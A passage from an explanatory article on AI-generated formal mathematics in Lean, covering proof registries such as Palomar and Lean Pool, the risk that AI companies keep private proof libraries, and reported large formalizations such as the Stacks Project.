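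| Palomar | People or AI | A readable statement, a valid proof and its sources | Software checks the proof, and an editorial standard applies | The entry keeps its original version |

According to Palomar, its software checks don't establish that a result is important, new or faithful to its source. A registered theorem is also less useful to later provers than one in a maintained library, because it may need repair before it works with a newer Mathlib. Lean Pool offers to take in registered projects and keep them working.

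### Private libraries

The founders of Tau Ceti hope much of AI-written mathematics will end up in an open library. In Buzzard's discussion, Bryan Wang predicted instead that each AI company would keep a private version, especially once a famous problem seemed within reach. A private library would let a company improve its own tools and claim full credit for the results.

The record so far is better than Wang expected. Besides Alexeev's code, Lean Pool contains the formalization of OpenAI's results on fluid flow. It accepts only projects with one of two open licences. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean FRO checked the code the next day and expressed "full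 confidence" in it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that dozens of other people also compiled it. The theorem's statement used a one-line definition already in Mathlib, so even this company's result relied on the shared library for its meaning.

Companies have a good reason to publish proofs. Computational Complexity describes Lean code as a time-stamp that lets researchers claim a theorem before they write it up. To check the claim, others need everything the proof depends on, directly or indirectly, so a company that publishes a proof normally has to publish the lemmas behind it.

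An organization that publishes proofs can still withhold its search tools and any lemmas that no published proof uses. If the published code lacks an open licence, people may be free to check it but not to build on it. Even openly licensed code may need more work before others can reuse it. For example, somebody had to add reusable interfaces to Lean Pool's fluid-flow project after it joined the archive.

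The most important case may be Axiom Math, which announced in November 2026 that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry. That field is one of the largest gaps in formal mathematics, and the Lean version has about 16 million lines, seven times as many as Mathlib. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company sees verified results as reusable building blocks for new proofs. The code could greatly extend what weaker provers can work on if people outside Axiom can import it, but otherwise only Axiom's own provers will benefit.

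No AI company appears to have openly refused to share such a library. This is only weak evidence that they are sharing everything, because a company has little reason to announce a library it intends to keep private.

In the earlier table of invented costs, the harder task costs $2 with the library and $20 without it. If the library is private, everyone except its owner pays ten times as much. If the owner also controls the only model strong enough to do the task without the library, nobody else can finish the proof.

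Outsiders could build their own version, and this gets easier as strong models get cheaper. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity. But separate libraries could easily be as hard to combine as Isabelle's two developments of polynomials. Outsiders would also have to pay for the strong model, and Tau Ceti's founders worry that the price of AI will exclude some researchers from this work. They suggest public funding and better open-weight models, but say they aren't sure how to respond.
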